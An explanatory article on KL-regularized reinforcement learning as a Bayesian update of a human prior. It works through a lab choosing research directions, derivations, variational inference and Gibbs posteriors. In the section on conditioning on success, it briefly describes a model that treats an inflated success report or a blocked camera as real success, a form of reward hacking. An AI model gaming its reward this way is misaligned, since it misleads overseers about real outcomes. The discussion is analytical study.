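# KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Update of a Human Prior

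## Human judgment, outcome rewards and the KL penalty

KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its choices while keeping it close to the model it started as. The starting model has usually been trained to imitate human choices. Further training raises the probability of choices that turned out well, while a penalty grows as the model's choices move away from the imitated ones. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The method is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular way to control such training and reports that most implementations use it as of 2026.

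The best policy under this objective has the form of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief from evidence. The imitated model is the starting belief, or prior, and the reward is the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this reading explains why the penalty works and that the usual reinforcement-learning reading does not. Their prior is a pretrained language model and their reward represents human preferences. They concede that the Bayesian reading so far gives limited guidance on choosing training settings. That choice matters most when human choices supply the prior and measured outcomes supply the reward, because the size of the penalty then sets how much weight human judgment carries against the outcomes. A badly chosen penalty gives human judgment too much or too little weight.

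Suppose a lab has to choose among four research directions, A, B, C and D. It starts from expert opinion and then runs pilot studies, which are small, cheap versions of the real projects.

| Direction | Probability from expert opinion | Mean pilot score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The experts' favorite, A, scored worst in the pilots, and C, which they gave a one-in-ten chance, scored four times as high. A lab would back A if it relied only on the experts and C if it relied only on the pilots. Pilots are noisy and experts are sometimes wrong, so the sensible answer probably lies somewhere in between, but it is hard to say where.

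### Policy, reward and imitation

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action or output a probability. The expert column above is a policy over four actions, though exactly what its 0.60 means is not obvious. A language model is a policy over texts, and Korbak and colleagues treat it as one distribution over all sequences of tokens, the word fragments such models produce. Most policies have a separate distribution for each situation, which for a language model is the prompt. The lab faces only one situation, so its policy is four numbers that sum to one.

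A reward is a number that rates an action or output, with higher numbers being better. In RLHF, it comes from a second model, which developers train to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. In training on mathematics or code, it can come from a program that checks whether the answer is right. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) uses a single objective for both cases and notes that only the source of the reward differs. The source matters a lot for weighing human judgment, because a reward that predicts human preference is itself a form of human judgment, while a checked answer or a pilot result is an outcome that can contradict the people whose choices shaped the model. In the lab's case, a direction's reward is its mean pilot score.

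Imitation training needs no reward. It adjusts the model to make a record of human choices as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. If the record held 100 expert choices, 60 for A, 25 for B, 10 for C and 5 for D, the policy that made the record most probable would have exactly the probabilities in the table. Imitation training is usually called supervised fine-tuning when applied to language models, and behavior cloning in robotics and control.

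This training produces the human prior, written π0. Further training starts from π0, and the penalty pulls the policy back toward it. A prior can also come from sources other than recorded choices. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests how web-browsing agents learn skills, describes its reference policy as a prior that may come from a language model, human knowledge or learned workflows.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that expert demonstrations are expensive and usually few, so a cloned policy typically needs further learning to perform well in a complex environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes another weakness of imitation in sequential decisions. A policy that errs little in the situations the experts met may err much more in the situations its own choices lead to. In the lab's case,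 even a perfect copy of its experts would choose A six times in ten, whatever the pilot results were.

### KL divergence

KL divergence compares two policies option by option. For each option it takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and then it averages these logarithms, weighting each by the first policy's probability:

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) / π0(y)]

The sum runs over all options y. Because the logarithms are natural, the unit is the nat.

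Suppose people pick the first of two options 80% of the time and the second 20%, and training has brought the model to 50% each. The first option contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.235 to the KL divergence and the second contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.458, for a total of 0.223 nats. If training continues until the model picks the first option 20% of the time and the second 80%, the divergence rises to 0.832. If the model always picks the second option, the divergence is ln 5 = 1.609, because the model picks that option five times as often as people do.

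The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the solution of the penalized problem from little more than this fact. The KL divergence is not a true distance, because its value depends on the order of the two policies. In the example, KL(π, π0) is 0.223 and KL(π0, π) is 0.193.

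The KL penalty puts the new policy first in the divergence, so it is large where the new policy often does something that people rarely do, and small where the new policy only drops a less common behavior. Starting again from 80% and 20%, a model that never chooses the second option has a divergence of only 0.223 nats, while one that never chooses the first has 1.609. Imitation training uses the other order. Fan and Lambert both show that maximum likelihood amounts to minimizing the divergence with the human distribution first, which heavily penalizes the model for giving a low probability to anything people do often.

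If π0 gives an option probability zero, any policy that uses the option has infinite KL divergence from π0, and no reward can offset that. Derivations therefore assume that this does not happen. *SkillShift-Bench*, for example, requires every action to have at least some fixed positive probability under the reference policy.

### The penalized objective

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, the average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. For the lab's human prior, this is 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.345. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on C, for an expected reward of 0.8. This policy would still be optimal if B had scored 0.79, and whether each pilot mean came from three runs or three thousand makes no difference.

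Korbak and colleagues call the equivalent in language models distribution collapse, in which the best policy under reward alone produces only the highest-scoring text, or the few texts that tie for the top. They note that researchers have seen this kind of training make a model's text less fluent and less varied in tasks including translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They also argue that a perfect reward would not prevent the collapse. This is more disputable, because someone who wants one best answer, as the lab might, has no obvious reason to want variety for its own sake. In the lab's case, the stronger objection to choosing only C is that the pilot scores are only estimates.

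KL-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes this instead:

expected reward under π − β × KL(π, π0)

β is the KL weight. A large β keeps the policy near the human prior, and a small one lets the reward dominate. Since the first term is in units of reward and the divergence is in nats, β is the expected reward needed to justify one nat of departure from π0. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives the objective in the form now usual for language models, with λ in place of β and the model right after supervised fine-tuning in place of π0. Computing the divergence exactly would require summing over all possible texts, so in practice a training run samples texts from the current model and averages the difference between their log-probabilities under the current model and under the fine-tuned one, as Lambert explains.

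Three candidate policies for the lab show the tradeoff. The first is the human prior unchanged. The second moves 0.30 of probability from A to C, which gives 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.05. The third puts all the probability on C.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from π0 (nats) | Objective at β = 1 | at β = 0.2 | at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human prior | 0.345 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
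| 0.30 moved from A to C | 0.525 | 0.347 | 0.178 | 0.456 | 0.490 |
| Everything on C | 0.800 | 2.303 | −1.503 | 0.339 | 0.570 |

At β = 1 the human prior comes out ahead, at 0.2 the partial move does, and at 0.1 the leap to C. The same experts and the same pilots thus support staying put, hedging or switching completely, depending on one number that neither the experts nor the pilots supplied. (The best of all possible policies at each of these weights is none of the three, and it has an exact formula.)

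Most practitioners would describe the KL penalty as a restraint on training. Lambert presents it as a guard against over-optimization, in which a model learns so much from one reward that it gets worse at everything else, and may even repeat itself or switch languages mid-answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a statistical version of this view, in which the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had training data, so that its scores remain meaningful. On this view, π0 marks a safe region, and a good β is whichever value produces good models. Korbak and colleagues instead treat π0 as a Bayesian prior, a starting belief that evidence revises. If that holds literally, β has a correct value, which the evidence determines.

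### Bayes' rule in odds and nats

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how far to revise a belief. It starts from a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence, and uses the likelihood, which is how probable the observed evidence is if a given hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the posterior. For two rival hypotheses the rescaling drops out and the rule becomes very short:

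posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of the other. The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. As the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* points out, a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence supports both hypotheses equally.

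A worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare concerns Marfan syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects one person in 15,000. A certain set of eye features appears in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 10. For a patient with those features, the odds of having the syndrome rise from 1 to 14,999 to about 1 to 1,500, so the patient is still very unlikely to have it. If the patient had started at even odds, the same evidence would have raised them to 10 to 1. The conclusion depends on the starting odds as well as the evidence, so the lab cannot get its answer from the pilot scores alone.

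Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends the logarithmic form as the better way to grasp how strong a piece of evidence is. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The Marfan patient starts at −9.62 nats, and the eye features add 2.30, for a total of −7.31. A second, independent sign of equal strength would add another 2.30. Because independent evidence adds up this way, ten weak results can together provide as much evidence as one strong one.

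KL divergence is in the same unit because it is an average amount of evidence. In the two-option example, suppose an observer sees individual choices and wants to know whether they come from the trained model (50% each) or from people (80% and 20%). Each choice of the second option gives ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 nats of evidence for the model, and each choice of the first gives 0.470 nats against it. If the model is choosing, the evidence for it averages 0.223 nats per choice, which is the KL divergence. After ten choices the observer has on average 2.2 nats, or odds of about nine to one. The penalty is therefore larger when an observer would need fewer choices to tell the trained policy from the human one.

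The lab's experts favor A over C by 0.60 to 0.10, which is odds of six to one, or 1.79 nats. If this is read as a prior belief, C needs 1.79 nats of evidence from the pilots to become as probable as A. The pilots showed a gap of 0.6 in mean score, and converting that gap into nats requires a conversion rate. The KL weight sets one, whether or not anyone had a reason for choosing it. A justified rate would depend on information missing from the table of means, chiefly how many pilots the lab ran and how widely their scores varied.

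This raises two questions. In what sense is the policy that maximizes the penalized objective a Bayesian update of the experts' opinion, and when does it only share the mathematical form of one? If the update is genuine, how should we weigh the confidence of a human prior against the number and noisiness of the outcomes?

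## Why the penalized optimum has the form of Bayes' rule

The policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula:

π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here x is an option, r(x) is its reward, and Z is the sum of π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all options. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the human prior π0 as the prior, the exponentiated reward in place of the likelihood, and Z as the normalizing constant.

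### Deriving the formula

The objective, written out option by option, is

J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/π0(x)]

At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one option to another cannot raise J. The gain from a little extra probability must therefore be the same for every option. That gain is the derivative of J with respect to π(x), and Fan sets it equal to a constant λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

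r(x) − β ln[π(x)/π0(x)] − β = λ

Rearranging gives ln[π(x)/π0(x)] = r(x)/β − (λ + β)/β. Exponentiating both sides shows that π(x) equals π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) times a factor that is the same for all options. The probabilities must sum to one, so that factor is 1/Z.

The multiplication comes from the logarithm in the penalty. Before normalization, reward adds r(x)/β to the logarithm of each probability, which multiplies the probability by exp(r(x)/β). A penalty on the squared difference between the two policies would instead add an amount to each probability, so the optimum would not have the form of Bayes' rule. With no penalty, the gain from extra probability would be r(x) alone. Options with different rewards could then never have equal gains, which is why the best policy under reward alone chose only C.

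Fan also shows that the maximum is unique because J is strictly concave. The proof assumes that β is positive, rewards have an upper limit, and π0 gives some probability to everything the new policy does.

### The lab's update

With the mean pilot scores as rewards, the formula gives the lab these policies:

| KL weight β | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from π0 (nats) | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
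| Very large | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.345 | 0 | 0.345 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.389 | 0.023 | 0.366 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.553 | 0.439 | 0.443 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.757 | 1.729 | 0.584 |
| Near zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 2.303 | 0.800 |

For any two options, Z cancels and the update takes the odds form of Bayes' rule:

π*(C)/π*(A) = π0(C)/π0(A) × exp[(r(C) − r(A))/β]

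The gap of 0.6 between the pilot scores of C and A therefore counts as 0.6/β nats of evidence, which is 0.6 nats at β = 1, 2.4 at β = 0.25 and 6 at β = 0.1. The experts' six-to-one preference for A over C equals 1.79 nats, so C becomes more probable than A when β falls below 0.6/1.79, or about 0.33. Between β values of roughly 0.327 and 0.343, B is narrowly the most probable direction, and A, B and C all have probabilities of 0.31 or 0.32.

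Only differences between rewards affect the result. Adding 10 to every pilot score multiplies every option's weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z. Rescaling the scores does change the result, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If a lab kept β at 1 but scored pilots out of 100 instead of out of 1, it would go from mostly trusting its experts to being practically certain of C.

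As β grows, exp(r(x)/β) approaches 1 for every option and the policy returns to the human prior. As β approaches zero, the odds in favor of the best-scoring option grow without limit. At β = 0.01, the gap of 0.3 between C and B adds 30 nats to the log-odds of C over B. The prior still breaks ties in this limit. If B had also scored 0.8, B and C would share the probability in the ratio of their prior probabilities, 0.71 to 0.29, whereas any split between them would score the same under the unpenalized objective.

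### Maximizing the objective means approaching the target

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives r(x) = β ln Z + β ln[π*(x)/π0(x)]. Substituting this into J makes the π0 terms cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

This identity holds for every policy π. Since β ln Z does not depend on π, raising J is the same as reducing the divergence from π*. The identity also gives a second proof of the formula for the optimum, without calculus, because a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

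We can check this with the three candidate policies compared earlier at β = 0.2, where π* has probabilities 0.16, 0.29, 0.52 and 0.04, and β ln Z is 0.470. The unchanged human prior is 0.627 nats from π*, so its objective should be 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.627 = 0.345, which matches the value found earlier. The policy that moves 0.30 of probability from A to C is only 0.074 nats from π* and scores 0.456. The policy that always chooses C is 0.655 nats away and scores 0.339.

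The penalty, KL(π, π0), measures how far the policy has moved from the human prior, and KL(π, π*) measures how far it still is from the penalized optimum. Training increases KL(π, π0) to reduce KL(π, π*).

### Variational inference and the evidence lower bound

Statisticians can often write down a posterior but not compute it, usually because Z is a sum over too many possibilities. For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible text. Variational inference avoids the sum by searching a family of distributions that are easy to work with for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. KL-regularized reinforcement learning does this with the family of all policies that the neural network can represent, and the identity above lets it do so without knowing Z.

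Korbak and colleagues make the posterior literal by introducing an imaginary yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means "optimal". They set the probability of O = 1 given x to exp(r(x)), which is a valid probability if no reward is above zero. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward ensures this without changing π*. For the lab at β = 0.25, subtracting the highest pilot score, 0.8, from each score and dividing by β makes the probability of O = 1 equal to 0.09 for A, 0.30 for B, 1 for C and 0.20 for D.

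Suppose the lab draws a direction from the experts' probabilities, keeps it with the probability just given, and otherwise discards it and draws again. It keeps about 24% of its draws, and the kept draws follow π* exactly, with probabilities 0.23, 0.31, 0.42 and 0.04. So conditioning the human prior on O = 1 gives the same policy as maximizing the penalized objective.

The overall probability of O = 1, here 0.24, is what statisticians call the evidence. Its logarithm is −1.43. For any policy π,

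ln p(O = 1) ≥ expected value of r(x)/β under π − KL(π, π0)

with the shifted rewards. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Multiplied by β, it is the penalized objective. The shortfall is exactly KL(π, π*), so the bound becomes an equality when the policy reaches the posterior. The experts' unchanged policy gives a bound of −1.82, which is 0.39 nats short.

O is an unobserved variable, introduced to turn rewards into something with the form of a likelihood. Whether the result should be called a belief is a separate question. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) identifies a shortcoming in how the usual version of this framing treats uncertainty.

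### Earlier versions of the identity

Physicists know this result, which is much older than language models, as the Gibbs variational principle. Among all distributions over the states of a system, the one with the lowest free energy (average energy minus temperature times entropy) gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). Replacing energy with negative reward and temperature with β gives the formula for π* when the prior is uniform.

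In statistics, Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, derived Bayes' rule from an optimization problem instead of assuming it. He treated inference as a process that takes a prior and a likelihood as inputs, and looked for the output distribution that made output information as close as possible to input information. The solution was Bayes' posterior, which makes the difference exactly zero, so the rule neither loses nor adds information. If r(x) is the logarithm of a real likelihood and β = 1, Zellner's criterion equals ln Z minus the penalized objective, so minimizing the criterion maximizes the objective.

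The statisticians who commented on the article disagreed about how much this proved. E. T. Jaynes thought that a derivation from information processing might persuade people unconvinced by arguments from logical consistency. Bruce Hill pointed out that Jensen's inequality, a standard fact about averages of curved functions, gives the same result. José Bernardo replied that the argument is only as strong as its choice of criterion, and he doubted Zellner's measure of the information in a likelihood. His objection is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the exponentiated reward replaces the likelihood and there may be no likelihood.

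The same form appears in control theory. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov studied a system that moves between states at random and a controller that can change the probabilities of the moves. The cost at each step is a penalty for being in a bad state plus the KL divergence between the changed and original probabilities. The best probability for each move is the original probability times exp(−v), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where v is the lowest expected total cost from the next state. The Bellman equation, which defines v recursively and is usually hard to solve, becomes linear when written in terms of exp(−v).

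In a later paper, *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, Todorov showed that the same linear equation governs the probability of a series of future measurements given the present state, a problem with no controller. He noted that control problems are a larger class than estimation problems, and only those with the KL form of cost have a counterpart in estimation.

### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

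Korbak and colleagues argue from this identity that KL-regularized training is Bayesian inference. They trace distribution collapse to the unpenalized objective itself. A language model that produces whole texts has no changing state to respond to, so maximizing that objective only means finding the best text, and more exploration would not prevent the collapse. The penalty changes the task to matching a distribution.

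They argue that a full distribution is useful even for a user who wants only one good answer, because it lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty. It also often leads to better single answers, since the most probable output is frequently poor, and methods that draw many outputs and compare them do better.

The most useful part of their argument is that it separates defining the target distribution from approximating it. The target need not come from a numerical reward. If a model must never swear, the target can be the prior with all texts containing swearwords removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. If the lab rules out A on ethical grounds, the same operation gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. A developer can approximate the target by training the model toward it, or by leaving the model unchanged and filtering its outputs, as in the lab's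 keep-or-discard procedure.

Fan's reward-weighted fine-tuning is another way to approach π*. It draws outputs from the starting model and trains the model to imitate each one with weight exp(r(x)/β). This minimizes KL(π*, π), whereas reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π, π*), but the target is the same. Because the target is defined separately from the training method, a developer whose model behaves badly can ask whether the target was wrong or the training failed to reach it. How closely training runs approach π* is an empirical question.

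Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework, citing what they call a double dissociation. Reward maximization leads to collapse without divergence minimization, which works well even without reinforcement learning. For example, Generative Distributional Control minimizes KL(π*, π) and gets results comparable to those of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. They infer that the success comes from minimizing the divergence, not from maximizing reward. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), restates the point by describing RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general.

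The dissociation supports only the weaker conclusion that a target with some spread prevents collapse. It does not show that reward is dispensable, because reward is part of the target, and without it π* is just π0 and there is nothing to learn. The identity is also an equality, so it supports neither description over the other. The same objective can be called inference or reinforcement learning with the reward r(x) + β ln π0(x) − β ln π(x).

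That reward is odd because it changes with the policy, and standard reinforcement learning assumes that it does not. But researchers have studied such objectives for years as a branch of reinforcement learning, and Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, calls them a generalization of the standard problem. The inference view is better for deciding what the target should be and where β comes from, while the reinforcement-learning view supplies most of the methods for reaching that target. The argument does not show that reinforcement learning is inadequate.

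Korbak and colleagues also note that their account did not yet explain why, in RLHF experiments, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula for π* partly explains this. If rewards under the prior have standard deviation σ and β is large, expected reward is higher under π* than under the prior by about σ²/β, and the KL divergence is about σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives a gain of about σ × √(2 × KL).

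For the lab, σ is 0.199, so at β = 0.25 the rule predicts a gain of 0.186. The true gain is 0.208. The explanation is partial because it describes optimal policies at different values of β, while the experiments tracked policies in the middle of training.

### Decisions in several steps

Many tasks involve a sequence of actions, with the penalty applied at every step. The natural extension is to treat the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions, as the option x. Its prior probability is its probability under the human prior, and its reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. The posterior is again the prior times exp(total reward/β), rescaled.

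Levine derives this using an optimality variable at each step and a uniform prior over actions. He notes that a non-uniform prior is no harder to handle, because it can be included in the reward. For a human prior π0, this means adding β ln π0 to the reward of each action. Inference then runs backward from the last step, computing for each state and action the probability that every step from then on is optimal.

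If the environment is deterministic, this is exact, and the posterior over trajectories gives the optimal policy. Writing text is deterministic because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. If the environment is random, the posterior no longer gives the optimal policy. The prior probability of a trajectory then includes the environment's random outcomes as well as the agent's choices, and conditioning on high reward shifts both toward those that lead to high reward. *Reinforcement Learning* calls this optimism bias and gives the example of a lottery, where buying a ticket looks like an excellent decision if we condition on having won.

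To see how large the error can be, suppose the lab must choose between a safe project that always pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The experts are split evenly, and β is 0.1.

| | Posterior over whole trajectories | Environment held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value assigned to the risky project | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| Probability of choosing the risky project | 0.97 | 0.05 |
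| Assumed chance that the risky project succeeds | 0.9998 | 0.2 |
| Reward the policy actually earns on average | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The posterior favors the risky project because it updates the probabilities of the lab's luck as well as those of the lab's choice. The value 0.84 comes from averaging exp(reward/β) over the possible outcomes and then taking β times the logarithm, so one good outcome can outweigh several bad ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this log-of-an-average rule and describes the resulting optimism as an artifact of exact inference. The rule resembles the one for deliberately risk-seeking control, but *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) points out that the two do not coincide, so it is unclear what the exact posterior optimizes.

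Levine traces the problem to the model's implicit assumption that the agent can influence the environment's random outcomes in exchange for a penalty. This assumption is true in Todorov's problems, where the controller sets the probabilities of the moves, but not for a lab, which cannot choose whether its experiment works. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the unconstrained posterior as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely.

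Structured variational inference fixes this by holding the environment's probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. The environment's probabilities then cancel out of the divergence between trajectory distributions, leaving a sum of KL penalties on actions. The optimal policy at each step still has the Bayesian form, proportional to the prior times an exponentiated value, but that value now uses the ordinary average over next states. However, the policy's trajectory distribution no longer matches the posterior. In the example, the objective for the best possible policy with the environment held fixed is 3.4 nats below the log evidence.

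Ordinary KL-regularized training needs no special step to avoid the error, because it samples trajectories from the real environment and its objective averages over them. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective of this kind for simulated control tasks, with a planning algorithm's choices as the prior. The paper's value recursion averages over next states, and intermediate penalty weights performed better than ignoring the planner or copying it.

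The danger returns when someone reweights whole trajectories by exponentiated reward. In the two projects above, reward-weighted fine-tuning would train the model mostly on gambles that happened to succeed. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reweights trajectories for language-model agents that cannot be retrained. The method runs many copies of an agent in parallel, periodically drops the less promising runs and duplicates the better ones, and includes the environment's responses in the prior. It beat prompting in three test environments covering online shopping, science experiments and crafting tasks, and with enough computation it also beat a standard form of reinforcement learning.

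Keeping the luckiest of many runs is reasonable when the user wants the result itself, such as a program that passes its tests. It is a mistake when the user takes the winning run as a plan for a new attempt, because its good actions will carry over without the luck.

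## What the posterior is a belief about

Bayes' rule revises a belief, such as whether a patient has Marfan syndrome. The penalized optimum has the same form, but its probabilities belong to options, and an option such as "fund direction A" is neither true nor false. Whether the optimum is a belief, and about what, depends on the reward. If the reward is the logarithm of an option's chance of success, the optimum is a belief about which options people would have proposed in the cases that succeeded. If the options are hypotheses and the reward is the logarithm of the likelihood, it is a belief about which hypothesis is true. With any other reward, it may not be a belief about anything.

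### Conditioning on success

Suppose each pilot either succeeds or fails, so the mean pilot scores are success rates. Let the reward be the natural logarithm of the success rate, and let β be 1. Then exp(r(x)/β) is the success rate, and the imaginary variable O becomes a real event, the success of the project.

If the experts made 1,000 proposals in the proportions of the human prior, 600 would be for A, 250 for B, 100 for C and 50 for D. On average, 120 of the A proposals would succeed, along with 125 for B, 80 for C and 20 for D, for a total of 345 successes. The four directions' shares of those successes are 0.35, 0.36, 0.23 and 0.06, which are the probabilities in π*. So π* is the distribution of directions among the experts' successful proposals. The normalizing constant Z is 0.345, the chance that an expert proposal succeeds.

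| Reward, with β = 1 | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean pilot score | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Logarithm of the success rate | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Both rows use the same pilots and KL weight. With logarithms, C gains ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 nats on A, and with raw scores it gains only 0.6. The raw version also equals the human prior conditioned on some event, but that event would need relative frequencies of 0.55 for A, 0.74 for B, 1 for C and 0.67 for D, and nothing in the pilots happens at those rates.

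Other values of β can have a meaning too. At β = 0.5 the success rates are squared, so the policy is the distribution of the experts' proposals given that the proposal worked in two independent attempts. Its probabilities are 0.15, 0.39, 0.40 and 0.05.

Even when the conditioning is exact, the conditioned policy is not a recommendation about which direction to choose. A lab that sampled its direction from this policy would succeed 46% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the unchanged experts and 80% for always choosing C. A stays common among the successes because the experts propose it so often, but a lab that trusts the success rates has no reason to choose it.

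Conditioning suits someone who wants a predictor. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a pretrained language model as a model of the world that predicts what text the world would produce. They count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, along with prompting, as a way to extract a conditional distribution from the model. On this view, a model trained first on human research proposals and then with their success as the reward would predict what people write when the research works.

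Such a model would revise more than the choice of direction. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure must already be buried there today. Similarly, conditioning a model on a project's success may raise the probability it assigns to the problem being easier or the lab being richer.

The model can also condition only on what it could observe. A camera may show a diamond in the vault because the diamond is there or because a thief has put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, a lab's inflated report of success meets the condition as well as a real success does. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether prediction is the best way to understand models trained on human feedback. The algebra doesn't resolve this, because it specifies the target distribution over outputs but not how a trained network produces them.

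### Updating on hypotheses

Suppose the four options are statements such as "A is the best direction" and "B is the best direction". The reward for each statement is the log-probability of the pilot results if the statement is true, and β = 1. The formula is then ordinary Bayes' rule, and the result is a belief about which direction is best.

This reading requires an assumption about how often pilots succeed. Suppose pilots of the best direction succeed 50% of the time, pilots of the others succeed 40% of the time, and the lab ran ten pilots of each direction, with 2 successes for A, 5 for B, 8 for C and 4 for D. A success is 1.25 times as probable in the best direction as in an ordinary one, and a failure is 0.83 times as probable. Because every direction had ten pilots, each extra success replaces a failure and multiplies that direction's odds of being the best by 1.25/0.83 = 1.5. The posterior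 is 0.22 for A, 0.31 for B, 0.42 for C and 0.04 for D.

These are almost the probabilities that raw mean scores gave at β = 0.25, because that β is close to the KL weight that converts mean scores into log-likelihoods exactly. Each additional success raises the log-likelihood by ln 1.5 = 0.405 nats, so over ten pilots a full point of mean score raises it by 4.05 nats. The exact weight is therefore 1/4.05, or 0.247. If the best direction succeeded 60% of the time and the others 30%, the right weight would be 0.08. Under either assumption, the number of pilots and their success rates determine the correct β. A similar calculation works for scores with Gaussian noise.

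The lab still has to choose a direction using its belief about which one is best. If it sampled from this posterior, it would pick the best direction 33% of the time, compared with 42% if it chose C. Sampling makes sense only when the lab will choose again and can learn from the result.

### Rewards that are only scores

Many rewards are not log-probabilities. A reward might be a panel's grade of a pilot's promise, or a model's prediction of which of two texts a person would like. The optimum is then a Gibbs posterior, which is a prior reweighted by an exponentiated reward or negative loss that need not be a likelihood. Statisticians call the multiplier in the exponent, here 1/β, the learning rate. It is unrelated to the step size of gradient descent.

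Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) argue in *A general framework for updating belief distributions* that such an update can still be rational. They start from cases where someone wants to learn one feature of a population, such as its median, without modeling the whole population. A loss function, which measures how badly a candidate value fits each observation, is enough to connect the data to that feature. They ask which updates are permissible when beliefs may depend on the data only through the loss.

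Their central requirement is coherence: updating on one observation and then on a second must give the same result as updating on both at once, with the losses added. They add four milder conditions:

- Restricting attention to a subset of the candidates before the update or after it must give the same answer.
- A larger loss must lower a candidate's probability.
- A loss that is equal for all candidates must change nothing.
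- Adding a constant to every loss must make no difference.

They prove that, with three candidates, the only update that satisfies all five conditions is multiplying the prior by the exponentiated negative loss, and they extend the proof to countably many candidates. If the loss is −r(x)/β, that update gives π*.

The condition about subsets is demanding. Suppose the lab rules out A on ethical grounds. With the KL penalty at β = 0.25, C ends with a probability of 0.54 whether the lab drops A before or after the update. If the lab replaces the whole penalty, including β, with twice the sum of squared differences between the two policies, C ends with 0.31 when A is dropped before the update and 0.39 when it is dropped after.

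Bissiri and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They choose the distribution that minimizes expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, and they show that the penalty must be the KL divergence if the update is to be coherent, meaning that updating on data in batches gives the same result as updating on all of it at once. This is a better reason for the KL penalty than convenience, but it applies only when losses add up across observations, and mean scores do not. If two batches of pilots gave the lab the same four means, updating on each batch in turn at β = 0.25 would raise C to 0.77, while updating once on the pooled means would leave it at 0.42. To be coherent, the lab has to use total scores as the reward or reduce β as the pilots accumulate.

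The argument also doesn't determine the scale of the loss, because multiplying every loss by the same positive number violates none of the five conditions. Bissiri and colleagues fix the multiplier at 1 when the loss is a negative log-likelihood. For other losses, they offer several ways to choose it but don't endorse one. For the lab, β = 1 and β = 0.1 are equally coherent, though C gets 0.15 under the first and 0.87 under the second.

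### Is a Gibbs posterior a belief?

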